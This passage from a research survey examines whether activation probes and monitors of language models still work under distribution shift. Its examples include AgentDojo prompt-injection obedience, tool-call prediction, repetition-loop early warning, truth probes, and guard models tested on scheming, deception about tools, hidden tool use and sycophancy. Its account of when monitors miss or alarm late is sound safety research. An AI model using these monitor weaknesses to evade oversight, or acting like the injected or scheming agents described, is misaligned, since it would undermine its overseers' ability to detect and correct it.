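| Model | Probe input | Held-out Nemotron steps | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Sparse features | 75.3% | 87.6% |
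| GPT-OSS 20B | Activations | 81.8% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Sparse features | 71.4% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Activations | 81.0% | 81.9% |

The BFCL scores look better than the in-distribution ones, but this probably comes from the mix of steps. About half of the held-out Nemotron steps need a tool. For BFCL, the share follows from the error rates that Tatsat and Shater report for the models themselves. GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 10.8% of the steps that needed one, called one at 56.3% of the steps that didn't, and disagreed with the labels at 16.4% of all steps. If t is the share of steps that need a tool, then

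0.108t + 0.563(1 − t) = 0.164,

which gives t ≈ 0.88. Gemma's error rates give the same value. Always predicting that a tool is needed would therefore agree with about 88% of the BFCL labels, and none of the four probes clearly beats this. They may still rank the steps better than chance, but the reported agreement rates don't show it.

The labels also describe what the task requires, not what the agent will do. On held-out Nemotron tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34% of the steps that needed one. The probe indicated a need for a tool at about 75% of these missed steps, compared with 74% of all held-out steps that needed a tool. Its output was therefore almost unrelated to whether the model would make a needed call. An operator can use the probe to catch omissions by comparing its estimate with what the agent does, but it is a poor predictor of the agent's choice.

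On BFCL, Gemma called a tool at 99.8% of the steps that needed one and 98.5% of those that didn't. Predicting a call every time would almost always have been right, so this benchmark could hardly test an action probe for Gemma.

Tatsat and Shater also trained a probe to classify the next tool call as low, medium or high risk, with labels based mostly on keywords in the tools' names. Agreement with the labels fell from 88–96% on held-out Nemotron steps to 44–53% on BFCL, but always answering "low" would have scored 86–89% on the held-out steps. The drop may be partly due to the labels, since the researchers had to fit BFCL's tools into risk categories designed for Nemotron. Testing whether a probe can forecast an agent's own tool calls would require labels based on what the agent does, tools absent from training, and a model that doesn't call a tool at nearly every step.

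## Does a probe still predict the choice when the model reasons before it acts?

As Raghav's restarted episodes showed, a prompt doesn't always determine what an agent will do. Long reasoning can make the choice even harder to predict from the prompt, because the model may write hundreds of tokens before acting, and random sampling affects each one. Switching from immediate answers to long reasoning is therefore a distribution shift of its own. Like other shifts, it can move the relevant information to a different direction, but it can also limit how well any early probe could predict the choice.

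How much reasoning reduces a probe's accuracy depends on the task. Cox and colleagues could often read a yes-or-no answer before the model wrote its explanation. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) finds that probes predict a reasoning model's answers well from the start of its reasoning on MMLU, but much less well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the model had to write out a rationale for synthetic logic puzzles, and a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the final answer no better than chance (a score of 0.178, versus 0.180 for chance).

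A low score like this could mean either that the activations don't yet determine the answer, or that they already determine it in a way the probe can't detect. Telling these apart requires a measurement that doesn't depend on a probe.

### Rerunning an agent from the same point

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed recorded AgentDojo episodes up to the step where the agent's prompt first contains an injected instruction. From this point, the episode's state, they let the agent finish the task eight times with reasoning off and usually four times with it on. A run counts as obeying the attacker if the agent makes a harmful call that contains the attacker's details, such as an account number.

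Let y be 1 if a run obeys and 0 if it doesn't, let p(s) be the chance of obeying from state s, and let ȳ be the average of p(s) over all states. The variance of y is ȳ(1 − ȳ) over all runs and p(s)(1 − p(s)) among runs from one state. The law of total variance splits the first into two parts:

ȳ(1 − ȳ) = Var[p(s)] + E[p(s)(1 − p(s))].

This follows from Var[p] = E[p²] − ȳ² and E[p(1 − p)] = ȳ − E[p²], which add up to ȳ − ȳ². The first part comes from differences between states, which exist before the agent writes anything. The second comes from differences between runs that start from the same state. Jia and colleagues call the first part's share of the total the read-time share:

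V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ)).

V is 1 if runs from the same state always have the same outcome, and 0 if every state has the same chance of obedience. A probe that reads the prompt activations gives every run from a state the same score, so it can explain at most a fraction V of the variance in outcomes.

Suppose there are three equally common states, and the agent obeys at these rates:

| | State A | State B | State C | V | Best possible AUROC at read time |
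|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate action | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Action after reasoning | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.77 |

The average is 50% in both rows, so the total variance is 0.25. In the first row, the variance between states is (0.5² + 0 + 0.5²)/3 = 0.167, so V is 0.167/0.25 = 0.67. In the second row, the variance between states is (0.3² + 0 + 0.3²)/3 = 0.06, so V is 0.06/0.25 = 0.24.

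The last column assumes a perfect probe that scores each run by its state's true rate. With ten runs per state, the second row has 15 obeying and 15 resisting runs, which make 225 pairs. The probe ranks 144 pairs correctly and 24 incorrectly. The other 57 pairs come from the same state and are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (144 + 28.5)/225 = 0.77. The AUROC drops from 0.94 to 0.77 even though the probe predicts as well as the prompt allows in both cases.

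### Reasoning leaves more of the outcome open

For Qwen3-8B, V fell from 0.91 without reasoning to 0.62 with it (95% interval for the drop, 0.22 to 0.38). Jia and colleagues also had other models continue from histories that Qwen3-8B had written.

| Model | Applications | V without reasoning | V with reasoning | Runs that obey, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | all four | 0.91 | 0.62 | 42% → 32% |
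| Qwen3-14B | banking | 0.81 | 0.64 | 94% → 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | banking | 0.53 | 0.30 | 6% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | banking, Slack | 0.52 | 0.39 | 62% → 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B | banking, Slack | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13% → 12% |

The drop is clearest for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron. Gemini's interval includes zero, and Qwen3-14B's excludes zero only under AgentDojo's stricter definition of a successful attack. For SmolLM3, most of the outcome was undetermined at read time even without reasoning. Even a well-trained read-time probe could therefore lose much of its accuracy when moved from Qwen3-8B to SmolLM3.

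The pooled V of 0.62 for Qwen3-8B is also higher than an operator would find in most single applications. With reasoning, V was 0.66 in banking, 0.47 in Slack, 0.46 in office work and 0.35 in travel booking. Pooling raises V because the share of obeying runs differs between applications, from 6% in office work to 67% in Slack, and these differences count as variance between states.

Qwen uses different sampling settings when reasoning is on, but they don't explain the extra randomness. Using those settings without reasoning only lowered V in banking from 0.91 to 0.90. Longer output alone doesn't explain it either. When the injected text told the agent to ignore its previous instructions, V fell only from 0.94 to 0.88, although the agent reasoned for about as long as it did when the text posed as a message from the user. Jia and colleagues suggest that text posing as a user message gives the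 agent two apparently legitimate requests to weigh, but they didn't test this directly.

Reasoning also changes which states are dangerous. The rates of obedience with and without reasoning had a correlation of only 0.61 across states. If a probe perfectly learned the rates without reasoning, a linear forecast based on its scores would explain about 0.61² × 0.62 = 0.23 of the variance in outcomes with reasoning, compared with 0.91 of the variance without it. The true value may be somewhat higher than 0.23, because estimating each rate from a few runs adds noise that lowers the correlation. This is only a rough estimate, because Jia and colleagues report no test of a probe trained in one mode and applied in the other.

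Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a similar difference for another choice. Their Qwen3-8B assistant decides whether to speak in a group conversation. A probe could read the decision at the prompt in a version that decides immediately, but only during the reasoning in a version that reasons first. But the immediate version had extra training on this task, so reasoning wasn't the only difference between them.

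### How the decision forms during the reasoning

To find out when Qwen3-8B settles on an action, Jia and colleagues cut its reasoning at 30%, 50% and 70% of its length and sampled four continuations from each cut. They did this only for states in which some runs obeyed and others didn't. In banking, the text up to the cut settled 36%, 55% and 62% of the variance that had been open at read time. If D is this share, the settled share of all variance is

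V + (1 − V)D,

which rises from 0.66 at read time to 0.78, 0.84 and 0.87. Slack gave similar values of D. For Qwen3-14B in banking, D hardly changed between 30% and 50% of the reasoning (0.30 and 0.32), then rose to 0.66 at 70%.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of each answer after every reasoning step and found that models often settle on a final answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. This is compatible with the gradual rise if each run settles suddenly but at a different point, because the average over runs then rises gradually. The two papers also study different choices, since it measures answers to reasoning problems and the other paper measures obedience to an attacker.

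Scalena and colleagues' probes could detect how far a model had got in forming its answer, even on reasoning tasks that weren't in their training data. Using the probes to stop the reasoning early shortened it by up to 55% with little effect on performance. These probes estimate whether the model has settled on an answer, which may transfer to new tasks more easily than predicting the answer itself.

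A probe that reads activations during the reasoning can also pick up the next option the model will mention instead of the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* places probes just before the model names a wrong option and trains separate probes for that option and for the final answer. Otherwise, a probe might seem to detect a change of mind when the model is only about to discuss an alternative.

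### Forecasting a run or ranking the risk

A probe can have a high AUROC without being able to predict what the agent will do in a particular run. Jia and colleagues therefore also compute a within-state AUROC, which compares an obeying run with a resisting one only if both started from the same state. A probe that reads only the prompt gets a within-state AUROC of exactly 0.5, because it gives both runs the same score. To do better, a probe has to use information from after the agent read the injection.

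The usual pooled AUROC mixes two kinds of pairs. If κ is the share of pairs that come from the same state, then

AUROC_pooled = κ · AUROC_within + (1 − κ) · AUROC_between.

In the second row of the three-state example, κ is 57/225, or 0.25. The between-state AUROC is 144/168, or 0.86, and the within-state AUROC is 0.5. Weighted by κ, these give a pooled AUROC of 0.77. With hundreds of states, nearly all pairs come from different states, so a probe can get a high pooled AUROC just by ranking the situations by risk.

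This can happen with text monitors too. When GPT-4o read the first 30% of the agent's reasoning in banking, its pooled AUROC was 0.58 and its within-state AUROC was 0.52. Replacing each run's score with its state's average raised the pooled AUROC to 0.64, so GPT-4o's judgments about individual runs added only noise to its ranking of the states. A DeepSeek model that reasoned before judging did better, with a pooled AUROC of 0.76 and a within-state AUROC of 0.74.

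*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a larger gap. Predictors that use an agent's first steps had pooled AUROCs of 0.73–0.75, but only 0.50–0.54 when comparing runs of the same task. Scoring each run by its task's failure rate, without using any of the run's steps, gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945. That figure is slightly too high because the failure rate includes the outcome of the run being scored.

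A within-state AUROC can't be computed with only one run per question. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that the pooled score then measures only how well a predictor ranks different problems. That is enough to pick out hard questions to send to a stronger model, but it can't show whether a probe detects that a particular attempt is going wrong.

The same limitation applies to the strongest evidence for early decisions in reasoning models. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool. Before the first reasoning token, the AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. It dipped early in the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. But the test compared different prompts, and one benchmark mixed requests that an available tool could handle with requests that none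 could. The probe may have detected whether a suitable tool was available, which largely determines whether a competent model will call one.

These results are compatible with Jia and colleagues' if the prompt nearly determines whether the model will call a tool, but not which of two conflicting instructions it will follow. Rerunning each tool request several times would test this. Esakkiraja and colleagues also computed the difference between the mean activations for tool-call and no-call cases just before the reasoning. With reasoning on, adding or subtracting this direction in the model's activations at the highest strength changed 11–79% of decisions. This shows that the direction can influence the action, but not that the model decided before reasoning, because they kept applying the change while the model reasoned.

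### Do activations reveal the decision before the text does?

Before running their experiments, Jia and colleagues predicted that probes would beat a text baseline, a classifier that used weighted word counts, during the first 20% of the reasoning. They tested this on states with mixed outcomes. Before training the probes, they subtracted each state's average activation so that a probe could not rely on how risky the state is.

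The prediction failed in all five settings. The probes' within-state AUROC differed from the baseline's by between −0.07 and +0.03, and every 95% interval included zero. The samples were small, so the activations may still have a modest advantage over the baseline, but there was no sign that a probe could detect a decision long before it appeared in the text.

Later in the reasoning, the probes often scored somewhat higher than the text baseline. In Qwen3-8B's banking runs, with the reasoning cut at 30% of its length, the probe's within-state AUROC was 0.77 and the baseline's was 0.64. For Qwen3-14B at the same cut, the probe scored lower than the baseline, 0.57 compared with 0.62. Length may explain part of the scores at these cuts, because obeying runs tend to have longer reasoning, so their first 30% is longer too. A monitor in real use wouldn't know the final length, so it couldn't tell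 when the reasoning had reached 30%.

Reasoning lowers the best score a probe could get before the model starts to reason, but probes scored below even that limit. On user tasks absent from their training data, probes and text baselines reached AUROCs of 0.64–0.80 at read time, while the repeated runs showed that 0.83–0.99 was possible.

Gao also found little benefit from activations when predicting whether an AgentDojo agent would obey. In cross-validation, features an operator can observe without access to the activations had an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.892 for the activation probe. On tasks where repeated attempts had different outcomes, adding activations to the observable features lowered the AUROC by 0.047 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.099).

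An alternative to probing an agent is to simulate what it does next. Jia and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the tool calls in four simulated continuations, without telling it which instruction was planted. GPT-5's within-state AUROC was at most 0.04 below the estimated ceiling. But the ceiling was computed from the outcomes of the same four continuations, so any judge that recognizes a harmful call should come close to it. The method also requires four continuations per check and may need a safe copy of the environment to run them in.

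### Alarms that come after the failure has begun

When outputs are long, a monitor's alarm may also be correct but too late. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats a pattern until it reaches its output limit. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models. Another language model marked where each loop began, and people checked the labels in the test data.

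The probes read the activations at every output token. De Negri and colleagues trained them to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop, and set the threshold so that at most 5% of the healthy validation responses triggered an alarm. The early-warning rate is the share of detected loops for which the first alarm came before the loop began.

To test transfer, they kept two prompt sources, competitive programming and medical reasoning, out of both training and threshold setting. The other sources covered mathematics, instruction following and general reasoning data. The table gives early-warning rates for ordinary linear probes. For comparison, it includes random alarms, which flag each token with a fixed probability, to show how often an alarm would come early by chance.

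| Model | Familiar sources | Random alarms | New sources, same threshold | Random alarms | Familiar sources, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

On the new sources, the Llama probe still raised an alarm on 100% of looping responses and the Mistral probe on 96%, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. But most alarms came after the loop had begun. The AUROC doesn't measure this delay because it uses each response's highest score, which may come long after the loop begins. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached the output limit also had an AUROC of at least 0.998, although it could never give advance warning. The Apertus result for new sources is less certain because it comes from only 24 looping responses.

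A threshold set too high for the new sources may explain much of the drop. On those sources, the probes flagged only about 0.3% of healthy responses, far below the 5% allowed. A stricter threshold produced similarly low early-warning rates on the familiar sources (last column of the table). Shorter responses don't explain the low false-alarm rate, since random alarms still flagged about 4% of healthy responses from the new sources. An operator could lower the threshold using only healthy responses from the new source, but De Negri and colleagues don't report how many early warnings this would recover.

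They also trained probes together with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers that require a second pass through those layers. These probes gave more early warnings on the new sources on average, but some results were poor. For Llama, one adapted probe warned before 95% of the loops it detected on programming prompts but only 2% of those it detected on medical prompts.

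## Does more varied training data fix the problem?

Many of the probes that failed to transfer were trained on a single dataset, so an obvious remedy is to train on many. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with truth probes in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They looked for a single hyperplane, a flat boundary in the space of activations, that would separate correct from incorrect text on every task.

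They first showed the problem with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that researchers often use to train truth probes. On Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression probe classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA examples correctly, but averaged 54% across eight other datasets, where guessing would get 50%. A difference-of-means probe fell from 77% to 51%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on the same eight datasets.

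### From one dataset to 41

Liu and colleagues then collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, such as sentiment, paraphrase, reading comprehension and turning tables into text. They trained on the 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks and tested on the eight from the other three (short factual questions, news summaries and sentence completion). In two further tests, they added training data from the test task.

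| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% | 63.3% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| The same, plus the other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% | 66.1% |
| All datasets, including the one tested | 79.1% | 71.6% | 68.7% |

The last column varies because the example questions in the prompt differed between tests.

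Training probes on other tasks raised their accuracy from near chance to about 70%. The probes were compared with two simple baselines, which were asking the model and using the probability it assigned to the answer. The difference-of-means probe beat the better baseline by 13 points for Mistral 7B, but by only about one point for Llama 2 13B.

The number of training tasks mattered more than the number of examples. Accuracy on unseen tasks generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks, while 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Ten examples from each of 41 datasets is only 410 examples, so a larger training set can't explain the improvement over the TruthfulQA probe.

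Two of the eight datasets used as unseen tasks, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, were also in the training data, with their answers rewritten as full sentences. The probes did no better on these two than on the other six, so the overlap probably didn't inflate the average.

A bigger limitation is that none of the false answers were the model's own mistakes. Some came from the datasets, and GPT-4 wrote others, including the false news summaries. Adding the test dataset's own examples (the last row in the table) raised the logistic regression's accuracy by 25 points on one set of summaries and 11 on the other, but by only 3 to 7 points elsewhere. Part of the larger gain on summaries may have come from the probe learning to recognize GPT-4's writing.

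### Forecasting the activations of an answer

Labelled datasets are scarcer than ordinary prompts, so in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) train a second model, the metamodel, without labels for truth or behavior. It learns to predict an answer's activations before the answer's first token is generated.

For each prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrote four answers with random sampling. The researchers averaged the layer-18 activations over all the tokens of each answer, then averaged the four results to get a target vector, μ. The simplest metamodel is linear:

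μ̂ = Wh + b,

where h is the activation at the last prompt token and W is a matrix of weights. A neural network instead reads activations from the whole prompt, which it either takes token by token or averages within 32 segments. Two other metamodels forecast a distribution of answer activations, so they also estimate how much the answers to one prompt will differ.

The score is

R² = 1 − Σ‖μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ‖² / Σ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖²,

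where μ̄ is the average target in the test set. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasting μ̄ for every prompt scores 0.

He and Jiralerspong trained metamodels on up to 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. They then applied the metamodels unchanged to WeirdChat, a catalog of 2,660 prompts linked to unexpected AI behavior, and IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that test instruction following. The table shows R² after training on all 500,000 prompts.

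| Metamodel | LMSYS, held out | WeirdChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last prompt token | 0.784 | 0.610 | 0.500 |
| Neural network, 32 segments | 0.874 | 0.731 | 0.684 |
| Neural network, all prompt tokens | 0.881 | 0.759 | 0.718 |

With few training prompts, the linear metamodel was best on all three datasets. As the number of prompts grew, it stopped improving much earlier than the neural networks, and they overtook it. Sampling more answers per prompt helped less than adding prompts. With 100,000 prompts, sampling 16 answers per prompt instead of 4 raised the neural network's R² on LMSYS only from 0.860 to 0.870.

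He and Jiralerspong conclude that covering more prompts helps more than repeated sampling. But new prompts from the same source add both examples and variety, so their experiment, unlike Liu's, can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require comparing equally large sets of prompts, one narrow and one broad.

Forecasts of how much answers to the same prompt vary also got worse on new data. One of the two distribution metamodels overestimated this variance by 30% on LMSYS and by about 85% on the other two datasets.

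The metamodel can have a high R² without being able to forecast a choice. The average activation of an answer probably depends heavily on its topic, language and format, which the prompt often determines. In another experiment, the metamodel forecast Qwen3.5's answer activations from the activations of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, reading the same prompt. R² was 0.806, compared with 0.856 when the metamodel used Qwen3.5's own prompt activations. Much of what the metamodel forecasts must therefore be predictable from any capable model's activations on the prompt, and a text baseline might forecast some of it too.

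To test whether the forecasts help predict behavior, He and Jiralerspong trained logistic regressions on the activations of real WeirdChat answers and applied them to forecasted activations. They compared the results with those of probes that predict behavior directly from the prompt activations. The comparison covered four groups of behavior, including deception and safety failures. Another language model labelled the answers.

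The neural network's forecasts had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than the direct probes in all four groups, though some gains were small. This metric is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when the behavior is rare. By AUROC, a different metamodel was best in each group.

Probes that read the real answers can tell apart four answers to the same prompt, while forecasts from the prompt cannot. The behavior test also didn't test transfer, because the researchers had used WeirdChat training prompts both to refit the metamodels and to train the behavior probes. It is still unknown whether a metamodel trained only on LMSYS would forecast behavior on WeirdChat.

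### Covering a domain and transferring to it

Studies have varied training data in different ways. *The Geometry of Truth* added opposite statements. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish translations on the two larger Llama 2 models. Kumar added writing styles, Kirch and colleagues compared sources of responses, and Kale and Vishwanath added harmless examples that resemble attacks. TriviaQA, the best single training set for correctness probes, covers many subjects.

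Each kind of variety can stop a probe from relying on a particular shortcut, but none helps with a shortcut that all the examples share. In Kumar's restyled data, for instance, the examples share the wording of the instruction to lie.

When a probe trained on several domains scores well on new examples from those domains, this shows that one probe can work for all of them. Only a test on a domain left out of training can show that the probe transfers to new domains.

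The two can be very different. Suppose each of seven domains has its own truth direction, at right angles to the others. In each domain, true and false statements differ by 8 units along that domain's direction, and every direction has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that adds up all seven directions keeps the 8-unit gap in each domain but collects noise with a variance of 7. The difference between a true and a false statement's score then has a variance of 14, so

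AUROC = Φ(8/√14) = Φ(2.14) ≈ 0.98

in every domain. In an eighth domain with another perpendicular direction, the gap is zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

Several of the best results from mixed training data show only joint coverage, meaning that one probe works on several datasets when it was trained on all of them. This is true of the combined truth probe of Ying and colleagues, the seven-dataset probe of Azizian and colleagues, and the sycophancy probes that Baez and colleagues trained on half of each dataset. The 79% in Liu's table also shows only joint coverage. When Azizian and colleagues left one dataset out of training, the probe did much worse on it.

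Three results are evidence of transfer: the 69–70% on Liu's unseen tasks, Kumar's results on new styles, and the LMSYS metamodels' forecasts on WeirdChat and IFEval. Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes and clean runs had mixed results in new applications.

### When one kind of example can replace another

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured coverage and transfer in the same experiment. Each probe reads conversations on Gemma 3 27B and detects either whether the situation is high-stakes, whether the assistant's reply could harm someone, or whether the reply follows the user's instruction. The probes assess existing text and don't predict a choice.

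Each property has four to six test sets, each representing a different kind of conversation. For example, the high-stakes sets include medical records and tool use. Checkervarty trained one probe on all kinds and another on all but the kind being tested, then calculated how much of the gain in AUROC remained without that kind. The experiment used conversations written by language models as well as examples from the same sources as the test sets. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

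| Property | Gain that remains, generated data | Gain that remains, real data | One kind to the others, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 95% | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 90% | 76% | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 67% | 51% | 0.59 |

Training on varied data produced nearly full transfer for high-stakes situations but much less for instruction following. Transfer could also work in only one direction. A probe trained on unjustified refusals did little better than chance on other failures to follow instructions, such as answering an earlier question again, but probes trained on those other failures kept 85% of the gain on refusals. These figures may slightly overstate transfer, because Checkervarty decided when to stop training using examples of every kind, including the kind left out of the training data.

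The results also help explain why Liu's probes needed only 10 examples per dataset. For a single kind of conversation, 7 to 17 examples of that kind were typically enough to achieve half the possible gain, whichever property the probe detected. When generated examples of all kinds were mixed together, high-stakes probes needed about 8 and instruction probes about 117. Examples of one kind of failure to follow instructions did little to help detect another, so each kind needed its own examples.

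*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more varied training data helps monitors detect new kinds of misconduct. The monitors were guard models, which are whole language models fine-tuned to flag unsafe conversations, so the results may not carry over to probes. The researchers started with a training set of ordinary safe and unsafe conversations, then added examples of other kinds of failure.

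A guard model trained on six added failures could do well on a seventh just because one of the six resembles it. Feng and colleagues therefore trained six separate models, each with one added failure, and counted how many cases at least one of them caught. If a single model trained on all six catches more cases than that, training on the combination must have helped. The table gives the catch rates for Gemma 2 2B, with each model's threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

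| Failure left out | No added failures | Caught by any of six separate models | One model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 27% | 46% | 44% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0% | 17% | 8% |
| Hidden tool use | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scheming | 14% | 36% | 70% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 36% | 50% | 43% |

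Training one model on all six types of failure greatly helped with scheming and somewhat with hidden tool use, but not with the other four. The comparison is a little unfair to the combined model, because six separate models that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%, which gives them more chances to catch a failure. But this can't explain the results on insecure code, where the combined model caught only 0.3% of cases.

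### Rare behavior and unforeseen shifts

More varied data can't help if the behavior is too rare to collect. If a model deceives its user in one answer out of 10,000, finding ten examples takes 100,000 answers on average, and someone has to recognize the ten. In Raghav's experiments, one model almost never leaked the secret when asked directly, which left too few examples of leaking to train a probe.

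Artificial examples only partly fill this gap. With enough real examples of the kind being tested, Checkervarty's probes typically approached an AUROC of 0.99–1.00. With generated examples of that kind, they leveled off at about 0.84 for instruction following and 0.95 for the other two properties, even as more were added. Prompts that a language model wrote after seeing real samples raised this limit by up to 0.23 for some kinds of conversation, but this method still requires some real samples.

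Generating varied data also requires knowing what to vary. Checkervarty gave the models that wrote the training examples either a general description of the property or a detailed one that listed the kinds of conversation in the test sets. With 590 examples, the detailed description raised the average AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84 for instruction following and from 0.88 to 0.93 for high-stakes situations, but made almost no difference for harmful replies. With the general description, adding examples sometimes lowered the AUROC. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the instruction-following examples, the AUROC fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590.

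Leave-one-out tests can't fully reproduce an unforeseen shift either, because researchers can only leave out a category they have already thought of. An alternative is to flag unfamiliar conversations, whatever makes them unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues did this by measuring how far a conversation's activation h lies from those of safe training conversations, using the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

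where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the safe activations. A deviation counts for more in a direction where safe conversations vary little.

Adding this distance to the score of a Gemma 2 9B guard model raised the average catch rate on the seven new failures from 31% to 38%. But the combined monitor also flagged 98% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone had flagged none of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the safe examples reduced this to 8% without lowering the catch rate. However, someone first had to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations were harmless.

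## Which probe designs transfer better than an ordinary linear probe?

More varied training data can stop a probe from relying on a shortcut, but usually only if someone has foreseen the shortcut. Another remedy is to restrict the probe to certain parts of the model's activations. An ordinary probe uses anything in the activations that separates the training examples, even if it doesn't affect the model's answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, instead looked for the parts that change the answer when altered. They expected these parts to stay informative on new data because the model depends on them to solve the task.

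### Finding what the model uses

One of their tasks is to determine whether a price lies in a range, for example whether $5 is between $3 and $8. Following earlier research, they assume the model makes two checks. Check L passes if the price is above the lower bound, and check U passes if it is below the upper bound. The model answers "yes" only if both pass.

To find where Llama 3 8B Instruct holds the result of check U, they use interchange interventions, which swap part of an activation between two prompts:

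1. Run the model on a source prompt in which U fails, such as one with a $9 item, and save the activation at one layer and token.
2. Run the model on a base prompt in which both checks pass, such as one with a $5 item. The model answers "yes".
3. Run the base prompt again, but replace the part of the activation that might hold U with the same part of the source activation, and let the model finish.

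If the replaced part holds U, the answer changes to "no". If it holds L, the answer stays "yes", because L passes in both prompts.

The remaining problem is to find the right part. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction q, of length one, and makes the swap along it:

h_new = h_base + (q·h_source − q·h_base) q.

This replaces the base activation's component along q with the source's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For each pair of prompts, the two-check rule gives the expected answer after the swap. The search adjusts q, but not the model's weights, to make these answers more probable. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. For the price task, one direction per check was enough, at the tokens for the item's price. They found L in layers 8–10 and U in layers 11–12.

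### From a mechanism to a prediction

The first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the part of the activation that should hold the result of a check can produce the model's answer in other prompts. It takes that part from a new prompt and inserts it into k base prompts, one at a time. The score is the share of these swaps that give the expected answer:

score = (1/k) Σ 1[answer to base prompt i after the swap = expected answer].

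If the model followed the rule and answered "yes" to a new price question, both checks passed. Inserting L from that question into base prompts where only L failed should then turn "no" into "yes", and so should inserting U into base prompts where only U failed. If the model answered "no", inserting one of the checks from that question into base prompts where both passed should turn "yes" into "no".

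Suppose the prompt uses a lira sign instead of a dollar sign, and the model wrongly says that an item costing 9 lira is between 3 and 8. If the model's activation holds a failed or unclear result for U, the swap mostly leaves the base answers at "no", and the low score correctly signals a mistake. But if the model mistakenly computes a clear pass for U, the swap turns the base answers into "yes" and the wrong answer gets a high score. The method measures whether the model's answer follows from a clearly computed variable, which is only a proxy for whether the answer is right.

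The second method, value probing, is cheaper. It trains a linear classifier on correctly answered prompts to read the variable's value, such as "pass" or "fail", from the part of the activation that the search found. The score is the classifier's confidence in its top choice:

score = maxᵢ pᵢ(h),

where pᵢ(h) is the probability it gives to value i. A pass probability of 0.97 gives a score of 0.97, and one of 0.55 suggests that the model may not have settled the check. Huang and colleagues expected low confidence for activations unlike any in the training data too, but a linear classifier doesn't guarantee this. If a shift moves an activation further from the boundary between "pass" and "fail", the classifier's confidence rises.

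### Ten changes to the prompt

Huang and colleagues tested these methods on five tasks. One was the price task. In the others, the model had to name the person mentioned only once in a sentence, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter when shown a passage from the books. Each task had two shifts that kept the correct procedure the same but lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

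The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. Confidence is based on the probability the model assigned to the first tokens of its reply. The ordinary probe is a correctness probe at the last prompt token, and the next column shows one at the site of the causal variable. The researchers chose all settings on data from before the shift.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Probe at causal site | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
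|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | Currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Price range | Typos | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Unrepeated name | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Unrepeated name | New wording | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.665 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| City's country | Japanese template | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
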